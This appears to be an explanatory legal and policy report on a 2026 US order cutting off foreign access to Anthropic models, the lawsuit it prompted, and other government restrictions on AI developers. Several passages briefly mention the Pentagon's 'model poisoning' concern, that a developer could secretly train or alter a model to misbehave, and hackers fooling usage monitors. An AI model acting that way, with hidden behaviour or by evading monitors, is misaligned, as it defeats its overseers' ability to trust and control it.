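Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued that it could never recover the competitive position it was losing. It also said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral" to its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion may well have lost valuable time, but "existential" is hard to accept without more evidence, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and Legion could still use Anthropic's older models.

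Anthropic did not join the lawsuit. When reporters asked about it, Anthropic referred them to an earlier statement that it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter quickly. The company had a more direct interest in the order than any customer, but it was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts, and negotiation was probably a faster way to get its models back on sale.

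The models became available again eight days after Legion sued, and Legion then dropped the case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, an announcement by its law firm, Spencer Fane. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process." No judge had ruled on Legion's argument that the department had exceeded its powers under export and emergency law.

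### Why a court would probably have dismissed the case

The Constitution allows federal courts to decide only actual disputes. If a dispute ends during a lawsuit, the case becomes moot and the court must dismiss it, however important the legal question is. Legion wanted a judge to set aside the June 12 letter and stop the government from enforcing it. After June 30, a ruling for Legion would have set aside a requirement that no longer existed.

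The D.C. Circuit's *United States Ordnance, Inc. v. Department of State* (2007) is an earlier example from export law. The State Department, which licenses weapons exports, had a policy of refusing licenses to U.S. Ordnance, an arms maker. The company challenged the policy, lost in the trial court and appealed. During the appeal, the department wrote that it would not bring a formal enforcement case, and that it would end the policy in two weeks and go back to considering the company's applications one at a time.

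U.S. Ordnance agreed that the letter solved its immediate problem. The case had also raised the broader question of whether the APA lets courts review the department's refusals to license weapons exports. The three judges declined to answer it because the answer would no longer affect the dispute between the two sides. With both sides' support, they also vacated the trial court's opinion, so the case left no ruling on the question that anyone could rely on.

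An agency could abuse this rule by dropping a measure whenever it seemed likely to lose and bringing it back after the case ended. Judges therefore do not treat a case as moot merely because the defendant has stopped the challenged action. Under the voluntary cessation doctrine, they ask whether the defendant can reasonably be expected to repeat the action and whether the original action is still causing harm. U.S. Ordnance had no evidence that either was true.

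Legion would have had a better argument on the first point, because the State Department had closed the matter behind its refusals, whereas Lutnick wrote that he might bring the license requirement back. But any new requirement would probably have followed a new event, such as a more serious jailbreak, and Legion's developers had regained access. A judge could reasonably have dismissed the case on those grounds, but Legion dropped it, so no judge had to rule on the point.

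Even if the order had stayed in force, the case would have faced another obstacle, because Congress exempted the Commerce Department's actions under ECRA from the APA's provisions on judicial review. A court can still consider claims that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution, but a claim that they acted hastily or gave poor reasons is much harder to win.

### Whether the department can do it again

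The Commerce Department still has whatever authority over Anthropic's models it had on June 12. In the last paragraph of his June 30 letter, Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider the decision "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments," but the letter could not give the department a new legal power. If the regulations did not allow a license requirement for ordinary hosted access in June, they would not allow one merely because Anthropic had broken a promise.

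In that sentence, Lutnick mainly tells Anthropic what to expect. Spencer Fane calls the result a "conditional reprieve" and objects that Lutnick set no criteria for a new requirement and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. The firm had represented Legion, so it is hardly neutral, but Lutnick's wording supports the criticism, because "should circumstances change" could cover a dangerous new jailbreak, a new model or a change of mind in the White House.

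A second order could take effect as quickly as the first, and the department could withdraw it before a judge could rule. Courts recognize an exception to mootness for actions that end too quickly to be litigated and are likely to affect the same party again. Eighteen days is too short to litigate, but Legion would have had more trouble showing that a second order was likely. A customer that lost access twice would have a much stronger argument. Legion could probably bring that claim itself, since a plaintiff that drops a federal case this early can usually file it again.

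## Which other AI developers have governments restricted or blacklisted?

The United States has restricted Chinese AI developers including Zhipu, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, and several other governments have barred DeepSeek from official devices. In October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on AI technology. Most of these measures limit what a developer can buy or what officials can use. The June order was unusual because the developer's own government used it to cut off ordinary customers abroad.

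### Zhipu and the Entity List

On January 16, 2025, BIS added Zhipu, a Beijing company that develops large language models, and nine linked companies to the Entity List of foreign organizations to which exports need a license. To list an organization, officials must have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that it is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides by majority vote, according to the BIS rule.

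The committee said in one sentence that the companies "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" by developing and integrating advanced AI research. BIS did not name a military customer, a project or a model. It was more specific about another company in the same rule, which it said was helping to develop lithography technology for making advanced chips in China. Zhipu replied that its listing lacked a factual basis (Zhang, 2025, *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist*). Outsiders cannot tell who is right because the test requires specific facts, which BIS did not publish.

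The listing requires exporters to get a license before sending Zhipu anything subject to the EAR, including chips, software and technology. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial, and Malay Mail (2025) reported that it generally refuses them. The rule took effect on the day it was published, without advance notice, but some shipments that had left by February 18 could go ahead. The June order made no such allowance for Anthropic's existing customers.

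Zhipu said the listing would not hurt its business much because it already had the core technology it needed. The company had reason to reassure investors, but it did continue to release models, and it sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Outsiders cannot tell how much better its models would have been with American chips.

Americans can still use Zhipu's models despite the listing. Zhipu's engineers could probably still use hosted American models after it too, although the June order later required a license for that kind of access.

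Both measures are based on the EAR. The committee had to reach a conclusion about Zhipu before listing it, but BIS could apply the June order to every foreign person without making a finding about any of them.

### Alibaba, Baidu and the Pentagon's list

Under Section 1260H of the 2021 defense authorization act, the Pentagon publishes a list of "Chinese military companies." According to the notice in the Federal Register (2026), a company belongs on the list if it meets the statute's definition, operates directly or indirectly in the United States, and either provides commercial services or makes or exports goods. The definition includes companies that the Chinese military owns or controls. It also includes "military-civil fusion contributors," which need not sell weapons but support China's defense industry through, for example, certain research partnerships with the state.

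On June 8, 2026, the Pentagon added Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, and Baidu, which develops Ernie, to its 1260H list. It had listed Tencent, another large AI developer, in January 2025. The list grew from 134 companies in 2025 to 188 in June 2026, after the Pentagon removed 10, according to the Takshashila Institution's *An Updated 1260H List*.

The notice gives the deputy secretary's conclusion that the companies qualify, but not the evidence about each one. China and several of the companies rejected the allegations, according to The Online Citizen's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to Chinese military firms list* (2026). Bloomberg's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China's Military* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had also published a list with Alibaba and Baidu on it in February and withdrawn it minutes later without explanation. President Trump was expected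 to visit China that spring. The withdrawal suggests that something besides the evidence affected when the Pentagon listed them, but it is little help in judging whether they belong on the list.

At first a listing mainly damaged a company's reputation, as WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) explains. Congress has since attached penalties to it:

- From June 30, 2026, the Pentagon may not sign or renew contracts directly with listed companies. A ban on buying from them indirectly follows a year later, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree*.
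- The Pentagon may not contract with a company that has hired a lobbyist who also works for a listed company, a rule that Morrison Foerster (2026) says took effect on the same day.

Holland & Knight (2026) adds that a listed company is more likely to face export restrictions on military users and to be added to a Treasury list that limits American investment. None of this forbids an American business with no Pentagon work from building a product on Qwen.

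In one respect the Pentagon treated Anthropic more harshly than Alibaba. The Section 4713 designation barred contractors from using Claude on Pentagon contracts as soon as Hegseth signed it, while the indirect ban on Alibaba does not begin until mid-2027. The comparison is a little unfair to the Pentagon, whose other security rules may already keep Chinese models out of sensitive work. But Congress gave contractors years to prepare for the Section 1260H bans, while Hegseth announced the Anthropic label only days before signing the designation.

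### DeepSeek on government devices

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025 when its free chatbot topped app store rankings around the world. Governments worried mainly about data, because DeepSeek's privacy policy said that it stored users' information in China, where the law requires companies to cooperate with state intelligence work. This is good evidence that Chinese officials could obtain what a civil servant types into the chatbot, though it does not show that they have.

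American officials first restricted DeepSeek piecemeal. The governor of Texas banned it from state government devices on January 31, 2025, and the Navy and NASA told their staff not to use it. In December 2025 Congress went further in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which requires the Pentagon to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or by High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind it. The statute names the companies, so no official has to make a finding about them.

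Other governments relied on general security rules:

**Australia.** On February 4, 2025, the head of the Department of Home Affairs ordered federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from their systems. The legal basis was the Protective Security Policy Framework, the government's own security rules. According to the order, a threat and risk analysis had found an unacceptable security risk, but the government did not publish the analysis. Private citizens could still use the app.

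On January 31, 2025, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs told government agencies and critical infrastructure operators not to use DeepSeek. It cited the risk of data leaking abroad and relied on existing rules against technology products that endanger national information security. The ban also covered some private companies, since they run part of that infrastructure.

These bans resemble the Pentagon's decision to stop using Claude, and Anthropic has never disputed the Pentagon's right to make that decision. An employer may choose the software its staff use, and needs little evidence to do so. None of these governments tried to stop private companies from doing any business with DeepSeek, as Hegseth tried to do with Anthropic on February 27.

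Two privacy regulators restricted the public's use of DeepSeek. Italy's data protection authority, acting under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, ordered the company on January 30, 2025 to stop processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek had told the authority that European law did not apply to its service. South Korea's privacy commission had DeepSeek suspend new downloads of its app in February, though existing users kept their access. The commission allowed downloads again in April after the company changed some of its practices. Both regulators were protecting people in their own countries from a foreign service, whereas the Commerce Department was trying to protect the United States by keeping foreigners from using an American one.

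The data argument applies only to DeepSeek's hosted service. The company also publishes its models' weights, and an agency that runs them on its own servers sends no data to DeepSeek. A ban on the model itself therefore needs another reason, such as the fear that its developer trained it to behave badly in certain situations. The Pentagon made this "model poisoning" argument against Anthropic. It is more plausible against a developer that a rival government can compel, but it still needs some evidence about the model.

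### China's draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a license. The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, according to MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). The ministries relied on the Foreign Trade Law and a regulation on importing and exporting technology. Unlike the Entity List, the draft names no companies.

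Of the 40 technologies, China would ban exports of 14 and restrict the other 26. The banned group includes AI that generates malicious code and alters it to avoid detection, models trained on sensitive national data, and agents that serve critical infrastructure, national defense or core government work, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. The restricted group includes AI-assisted tools for finding software vulnerabilities, the ability that worried American officials about Mythos. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that a model of any size would need a license if it was trained on "important data," a legal category one step below "core data," the most sensitive category.

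The commerce ministry's stated reason is that someone could use such tools to attack critical infrastructure, defense systems or government networks. It did not cite an incident or accuse a particular developer. It also called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country (Xie and Huang, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). Calling it routine understates its significance, because the draft covers some of China's most successful exports.

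#### What the draft leaves alone

A ministry spokesperson said in an interview that the main test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, and applied this test to several ways of selling a model abroad (ifeng, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026).

Suppose a hospital in Jakarta wants to use a Chinese model in the restricted group:

| How the hospital gets the model | Treatment under the draft |
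|---|---|
| Through a website, an app or a programming interface | Outside the controls on large models |
| As a lightweight version that runs on its own devices | Outside the controls on large models |
| From a cloud service that the developer owns abroad | A controlled export, but the developer can get an automatic license |
| As a full copy on the hospital's own servers | A controlled export that needs a license |
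| By downloading weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

A developer that wants to publish the weights of a new model in the restricted group would need an automatic license, which the ministry says it would grant almost as soon as the developer reports the release. Publishing weights is the one kind of export that nobody can reverse, so if the ministries cared only about security, they would probably be stricter with open releases than with a copy for one hospital. They evidently also want Chinese models to spread, and the ministry said that supporting open-source development was one of its aims.

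The spokesperson described the exemption for hosted access only for restricted models, not banned ones. The explanation also concerned large models, so it is less clear how the separate entry for finding vulnerabilities would apply to a hosted service built for that purpose.

#### The registration duty

The draft is not yet law, but part of the announcement took effect immediately. Since October 16, companies have had to register before they export any of the listed technologies, even if the export was already under way. This applies when they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or come under foreign ownership or control. They must report the technology's recipient, destination, purpose and approximate price. Companies have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

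China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* reports that China's investment security office blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, a developer of AI agents, earlier in 2026 and ordered the parties to undo it. The rule about foreign control came after this case.

The commerce ministry can also require registration in other cases by notifying a company. This power resembles the American "is informed" letter, but a company told to register has to supply information, while Anthropic had to stop until it had a license.

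In practice, registration may work more like a license than the announcement suggests. A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster reported in October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights." Neither company had confirmed the report when it appeared. If companies obtain these rights by registering, officials can presumably withhold them.

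Public comments closed on November 15, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December. Registration will remain compulsory until a final version takes effect. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the flow of models, though it is not doing so. The automatic licenses support that reading, because they put very little burden on developers now but give officials a way to refuse licenses later.

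#### How it differs from the June order

China's draft would control the movement of technology but leave most hosted use unrestricted. The June order required a license for hosted use as well, so the Jakarta hospital could not have asked Fable 5 to summarize a medical journal. China's test resembles the one that critics of the June order found in BIS's own regulations, under which whether something counts as an export depends on what the developer sends or reveals.

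The security argument for China's approach is that a developer hosting a model can watch how customers use it and close accounts, but loses that control when it hands over a copy. This assumes that monitoring works. A hacker who fools the monitors can do as much damage through a website as with a copy of the weights, which is roughly what American officials feared in June.

The procedures also differed. The Chinese ministries published a draft list with technical thresholds for most entries, so a Chinese developer can work out fairly well which products need a license. They invited comments for a month, although they imposed registration without waiting for them. Lutnick sent a confidential letter to one company, so Google or OpenAI could only guess from Anthropic's experience which of their own products needed a license.

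### Limits that developers set themselves

Some developers themselves refuse to serve certain foreign customers. In September 2025, nine months before the June order, Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies from using Claude, wherever they operate. The rule covers any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in a country where Anthropic does not offer its services. OpenAI began blocking API requests from China and other unsupported places in July 2024.

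Anthropic's reasons overlapped with the government's. It said Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to improve their own models through distillation. In February 2026, Amodei said that cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue, and that the Pentagon had listed some of them as Chinese military companies. The revenue figure is his own, but the policy makes it harder to portray Anthropic as careless about Chinese access.

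Anthropic's September 2025 rule and the June order covered different people. Anthropic's rule depends on who owns the customer, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company lost access to Claude even if all its staff were Singaporean, while a Chinese citizen working for a French bank in Paris kept it. The June order covered both, as well as the bank. Ownership is easier to check than nationality because a company has to provide records about itself only once, though a determined buyer can conceal its ownership by using a reseller.

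A developer's limit on access is legally a term of service, which the developer can change at any time. A customer who evades it may lose an account, but breaking the term is not in itself an export offense. The customer also has less protection than under a government order, because the constitutional right to notice and a hearing applies only to governments.

Officials can blur this distinction by asking a developer to drop a customer, as a source close to Anthropic says they did with the South Korean telecommunications company. The customer therefore had no order to challenge in court.

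### The measures side by side

| Who acted | Against whom | Legal basis | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS, January 2025 | Zhipu and nine linked companies | ECRA and the EAR | Exporters need a license to send them any item subject to the EAR, and BIS usually refuses |
| Pentagon, June 2026 | Alibaba, Baidu and others | Section 1260H and later defense acts | No direct Pentagon contracts; a ban on indirect purchases starts in June 2027 |
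| Texas, January 2025 | DeepSeek | Governor's order | No use on state government devices |
| US Congress, December 2025 | DeepSeek and High-Flyer | Defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 | The Pentagon must remove their AI from its systems |
| Australia, February 2025 | DeepSeek | Protective Security Policy Framework | Federal agencies must remove its products |
| Taiwan, January 2025 | DeepSeek | Rules on products that endanger information security | No use by agencies or critical infrastructure operators |
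| Italy, January 2025 | DeepSeek | General Data Protection Regulation | DeepSeek must stop processing Italian users' data |
| South Korea, February 2025 | DeepSeek | Privacy law | No new downloads until April 2025 |
| China, October 2026 | Exporters of 23 AI technologies | Foreign Trade Law and technology export regulation | Registration now; bans and licenses if the draft becomes final |
| Pentagon, March 2026 | Anthropic | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Exclusion from Pentagon work; the § 4713 exclusion remains in force |
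| BIS, June 2026 | Anthropic | ECRA and the EAR | No foreign access to two models without a license, for 18 days |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Companies under Chinese control | Its own terms of service | No access to Claude, wherever they operate |

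## How can a security designation be removed?

A security designation can end in four ways: the agency withdraws it, the agency and the company reach a settlement, a court sets it aside, or Congress overrides it by statute. The time this takes varies widely. The Commerce Department withdrew the June order after 18 days. Hesai and DJI, two companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, sued in 2024 and were still on the list after an appeals court partly agreed with them in August 2026. After a designation is removed, the agency can usually designate the same company again.

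| Route | Who decides | Test | Time taken in past cases | Can the agency designate again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | The agency head, or a committee for the Entity List | Mostly the agency's own judgment | 18 days for the June order | Yes |
| Settlement | The agency and the company | Whatever the two sides agree | 8 months for Sandvine, about a year for ZTE | Yes, especially if the company breaks its promises |
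| Court ruling | Federal judges | Whether the agency obeyed the law and had enough evidence | 4 months for Xiaomi; more than 2 years for Hesai, without removal | Usually, with new evidence or a fairer procedure |
| Act of Congress | Both houses and the president | None, within constitutional limits | Months or years | Only as far as the new law allows |

### Whether the Pentagon has to review its designations

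Section 4713 of Title 41 of the U.S. Code requires an agency head to review every determination made under the section each year and "promptly amend any covered procurement action as appropriate." This duty appears to cover Anthropic even though Hegseth used the emergency exception, because the exception changes when the agency must give notice but still requires the same written determination. Hegseth signed the determination on March 3, 2026, so the first review should take place by about March 2027.

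The review may not help Anthropic much. The statute sets no test for keeping an exclusion in place, gives the supplier no role in the review and does not require the agency to publish the result. Hegseth can also delegate the review to an official one level below his deputy. Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum against Anthropic, is an under secretary, so he is probably senior enough to conduct it.

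The power to exclude suppliers under Section 4713 ends on December 31, 2033. Congress originally granted the power for five years and extended it in 2022, so Congress may well extend it again. If it doesn't, the Pentagon will need some other legal basis for excluding Claude.

Section 3252 does not require the Pentagon to review designations, and it sets no date for them to expire. If the California court had upheld the designation before it, the Pentagon could have kept it indefinitely. Congress also made such designations easier to issue in December 2024. It removed the requirement for a joint recommendation from the Pentagon's acquisition chief and its chief information officer, and the limit on how far down the hierarchy the secretary could delegate the decision.

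The Pentagon has a clearer duty to update its list of Chinese military companies. Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026) explains that the Pentagon must add or delete companies at least once a year through 2030. It removed 10 companies in June 2026, which suggests that regular reviews can lead to removals, at least for a list that long.

### Withdrawal by the agency

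An agency that can designate a company a security risk can generally withdraw the designation. Lutnick ended the June order with a letter and didn't need any other department's agreement.

The Entity List is harder to leave. A listed company has to apply in writing to the End-User Review Committee, the group of departments that controls the list, and explain why it should be removed. The committee adds companies by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote, so any member, such as the Pentagon or the State Department, can block a removal. A department that disagrees with the outcome can appeal to more senior officials.

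This rule makes sense if wrongly removing a dangerous buyer would do more harm than wrongly keeping a harmless one. But it also means a listing based on weak evidence can stay in place because a single department still supports it. The APA exemption for export decisions limits what a court can do about such a listing.

A withdrawal may also change very little. The Pentagon listed Hesai, which makes lidar, the laser sensors that help cars detect their surroundings, in January 2024 without warning or a hearing, according to Todd (2026), in *Litigators of the Week*. Hesai sued that May. By August the Pentagon was preparing to remove it because government lawyers had concluded that they could not win, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Chinese Sensor Firm Gets DoD Relief*, which cited the Financial Times. In October the Pentagon removed Hesai, then immediately listed it again on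 new, stronger grounds.

### Settlement

In a settlement, the company usually changes its behavior in return for removal. BIS added Sandvine, a Canadian maker of equipment for monitoring internet traffic, to the Entity List in February 2024. BIS said the Egyptian government had used Sandvine's products for censorship and mass surveillance. Sandvine changed its leadership and business model and began leaving dozens of countries with poor human rights records, and the committee removed it from the list that October.

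A company can face new restrictions if its settlement fails, as the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE did. BIS listed ZTE in March 2016 for evading American sanctions on Iran, and removed it a year later after it agreed to plead guilty and pay a large penalty. In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible and banned all American exports to it. ZTE nearly went out of business. It got the ban lifted in July by paying another $1 billion, putting $400 million in escrow and replacing its board.

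Anthropic's arrangement with the Commerce Department is similar in form, since Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if the company broke its commitments. Unlike ZTE, which had admitted to crimes, Anthropic made its promises without admitting wrongdoing.

A settlement with the Pentagon would be harder to reach. Accepting the disputed "all lawful uses" clause would probably have been enough in March, but it would not address the government's later stated fear that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model. To address that fear, the two sides might have to agree on how the Pentagon tests each new version and what happens if one fails.

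### A court ruling

Judges review whether the agency followed the statute and the Constitution, had enough evidence and explained its decision. They do not decide for themselves whether the company is dangerous, so a company can win if the agency failed on one of these points, without proving that it is harmless.

#### Xiaomi and WuXi

The phone maker Xiaomi won quickly because the Pentagon had little evidence against it. The Pentagon listed Xiaomi in January 2021 as a "Communist Chinese military company" under a 1999 law, and a presidential order would have barred Americans from investing in it. The Pentagon relied mainly on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and on an award its founder, Lei Jun, had received for contributing to Chinese socialism.

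On March 12 Judge Rudolph Contreras granted Xiaomi a preliminary injunction. The law covered companies owned by, controlled by or affiliated with the Chinese military. Contreras held that neither Xiaomi's work on 5G and AI nor its founder's award from China showed such a connection, since those technologies were becoming standard in consumer electronics and hundreds of entrepreneurs had received the award. The government chose not to appeal and agreed in May to remove Xiaomi from the list. The judge entered a final order on May 25, about four months after the listing.

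Xiaomi's case is only a partial guide to later ones because Section 1260H, under which the Pentagon now lists companies, has a broader definition.

Even under the broader definition, the Pentagon needs accurate facts to support a listing. On August 7, 2026, Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia issued a preliminary injunction for WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that does research and manufacturing for drug makers. He found all three of the Pentagon's reasons for listing it factually deficient, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). The opinion, *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), compares a listing to a "scarlet letter" that warns others away. The injunction stops the Pentagon from enforcing the listing during the case, but it is not a final ruling.

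#### Hesai and DJI

Hesai and DJI have won parts of their cases without getting off the Pentagon's list. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Hesai argued that the Pentagon had no legitimate basis for listing it and had violated its due process rights. The trial judge ruled against Hesai in July 2025. On August 18, 2026, the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had made procedural errors, in an opinion by Judge Garcia (2026). The court sent the decision back for correction but left Hesai on the list in the meantime.

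DJI, the world's largest drone maker, has been on the list since 2022. It sued in October 2024, arguing that the Chinese military does not own or control it and that it does not contribute to China's defense industry, Han reported. It lost in the trial court and appealed a year after suing. The D.C. Circuit ruled partly for each side in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), an opinion Garcia also wrote, issued four days before *Hesai*.

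According to DealStreetAsia's *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist*, the trial judge was wrong to rely only on unclassified evidence in finding that DJI contributes to China's defense industry. The lower court must now reconsider. This may not help DJI, because the classified evidence could strengthen the Pentagon's case, and DJI may be unable to see or answer it.

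#### What a judge can order

A company that wins a final ruling may still have to wait for relief. Judges can set a designation aside, which ends it, or send it back to the agency and leave it in force, as the D.C. Circuit did with Hesai. They weigh how serious the agency's mistakes were against the disruption that canceling the decision could cause. In one environmental case, the Ninth Circuit left a flawed decision in place partly because canceling it might have caused blackouts.

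Removal can take years, even after a successful court challenge. In July 2010 the D.C. Circuit told the State Department to reconsider its designation of the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition group, as a terrorist organization, because the department had not let the group see and answer the unclassified evidence. Nearly two years later the department still had not made a new decision, so the court gave it four months to make one. The department removed the designation in September 2012.

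Anthropic did much better in California, where it won on substantive as well as procedural grounds. The court also found a permanent injunction justified, because canceling the designation would not stop other agencies from carrying out the president's instruction again. The government had refused to agree to a court order against the measures, which made it hard to argue that it would not reimpose them.

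### An act of Congress

Congress can end a designation by passing a law that names the company or by changing the law that authorized the designation. Either requires a majority in both houses and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto. Congress would most likely use the annual defense authorization act, because it passes one nearly every year and regularly uses it to amend purchasing law. Both recent changes to Sections 3252 and 4713 were in defense acts.

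If Congress added a requirement of deception to Section 4713, it could prevent a new designation more reliably than a court ruling can. Every agency would have to meet that requirement, whereas a ruling against the Pentagon's evidence would leave the Pentagon free to look for better evidence. The change would not cancel existing designations unless Congress said so.

Congress is often stricter than the agencies. In June 2018 the Senate voted to restore the penalties on ZTE that the Commerce Department had agreed to lift, but the final defense act did not include the provision. Congress has also banned DeepSeek from Pentagon systems by name, so the Pentagon could not lift that ban even if it decided the risk had passed.

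Legislation is probably the slowest route for Anthropic. President Trump personally ordered agencies to stop using the company's technology, so he might veto a bill that ended the designation. Supporters would then need votes from many members of his own party to override him.

### Why one court's judgment does not end the other designation

Judge Lin could cancel only the Section 3252 designation because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority to review exclusions under Section 4713. For the same reason, the D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon did not restore the Section 3252 designation. The government would have to win an appeal in the Ninth Circuit to do that.

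Anthropic's victory in California removed the narrower of two overlapping bans. To remove every formal ban, Anthropic has to keep that victory and also win the case in Washington. If the full D.C. Circuit struck down the Section 4713 designation and the Ninth Circuit later restored the Section 3252 one, only the narrower ban would apply. Contractors would have to keep Claude out of a missile control system but could use it in the Pentagon's payroll software, because routine administrative programs are not national security systems.

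### What officials have said since September

In early September, two senior officials publicly disagreed about Anthropic. Asked whether he trusted Amodei, Lutnick told Axios, "We trust Anthropic." He added, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." The next day Michael wrote on X that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" at the Pentagon and for the defense industry, Curi reported.

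Michael was right about the law, because the Section 4713 designation was still in force and Lutnick had no power to lift it. The two men also had somewhat different concerns. Lutnick's department had gotten the safeguards and promises it wanted, while the Pentagon worried about what Anthropic might build into a model for the military. Lutnick's remark is still modest evidence in Anthropic's favor, because the Pentagon's argument had come to depend on whether the government could trust the company.

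By October the Pentagon had not softened its position. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael told The Information that Anthropic's return was not up for discussion. That is a poor sign for talks, although in March, after arguing for the designation, Michael was still trying to reach a deal.

Michael's influence has also grown. He is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on AI, and is responsible for the government's relationship with AI developers. In the same interview, he agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line and cited the June order as an example of the government's willingness to act. Anthropic may therefore find it harder to keep its dispute with the Pentagon from affecting its good relations with the Commerce Department.

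### What a rehearing would change

A win before the full D.C. Circuit could mean several things, depending on the judges' reasons:

| Reason for the win | What the Pentagon could do next |
|---|---|
| The statute covers only deceptive or subversive acts | Designate Anthropic again only with evidence that it might commit one |
| Anthropic should have had notice first | Give notice, wait up to 30 days for a reply and decide again |
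| Hegseth should have considered milder measures | Explain why they would not work, or impose a narrower exclusion |
| Officials were punishing protected speech | Designate Anthropic again only for reasons unrelated to its speech |

The first and last would help Anthropic most. If it won only on notice, the judges might send the decision back and leave the exclusion in force, as they did with Hesai. Anthropic evidently thinks recent decisions can help it. According to the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, it sent the panel a new ruling, almost certainly *Hesai*, on August 19, the day after that case was decided.

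Even a complete win would not put Claude back on the Pentagon's own systems, because the department can choose its suppliers. Michael said in September that about 90% of the department's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Moving back would add cost and disruption, and Pentagon officials would have little reason to accept either while they distrust the company.

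Contractors would notice the difference sooner. An aircraft maker could use Claude to write software for a Pentagon contract without breaking a formal ban, unless the contract prohibited it. Anthropic would also lose the label that has worried customers who do no business with the military. Some contractors would probably still avoid Claude for fear of annoying the Pentagon.

If Anthropic loses, the exclusion stays and the company can ask the Supreme Court to take the case, normally within 90 days, though the Court turns down most such requests. The next scheduled chance for a change would then be the yearly review. If the Pentagon refused to lift the exclusion then, Anthropic might be able to file a new petition, as it did after Hegseth's refusal in June. But the panel's broad definition would still bind later panels, so Anthropic would need to show that the facts had changed.

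Anthropic might have at least one new fact to support removing the designation. Constantin reports that a presidential memorandum in June barred vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying, without government approval, a model the military depends on. Anthropic could argue that this rule is a milder way than the designation to prevent the interference the Pentagon fears. The Pentagon could reply that the rule protects models already in use, while the Pentagon's main concern is how Anthropic trains the next one.

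## What rules should govern the power to cut off a model or blacklist its maker?

Most people in these disputes accept that the government should have some power over AI developers. Anthropic accepts that officials should be able to block an unsafe model and that the Pentagon may buy from someone else. The two sides disagree about how much officials should have to publish and prove when they use such a power, and how much outside review they should face. By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals on the subject, but none had become law.

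### The voluntary review and the House letter

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day review, in which developers share their most advanced models with federal agencies before releasing them. Trump had planned a 90-day review but dropped it after industry leaders argued that it would slow American developers in their competition with China, according to R Street, a think tank that favors limited government. The final order rules out any compulsory license or clearance for frontier models. Some supporters of oversight thought it should have gone further. One of them, Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, wrote in a comment quoted by Just Security that the order "drew the right map" but "stopped at the trailhead" because it was not binding.

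Ten days later, the Commerce Department showed that a review before release did not protect a developer afterwards. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, points out that American and British testers had examined Fable 5 before its launch. The executive order was only a week old at the launch, so most of that testing probably took place under older arrangements.

R Street overstates slightly in calling the June order the preclearance regime that Trump had disclaimed. Anthropic launched Fable 5 without needing permission, and American users never needed a license. But a developer that fears losing a model three days after launch has good reason to seek approval first, even if no law requires it. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described a bill requiring approval before release as formalizing what the administration was already doing.

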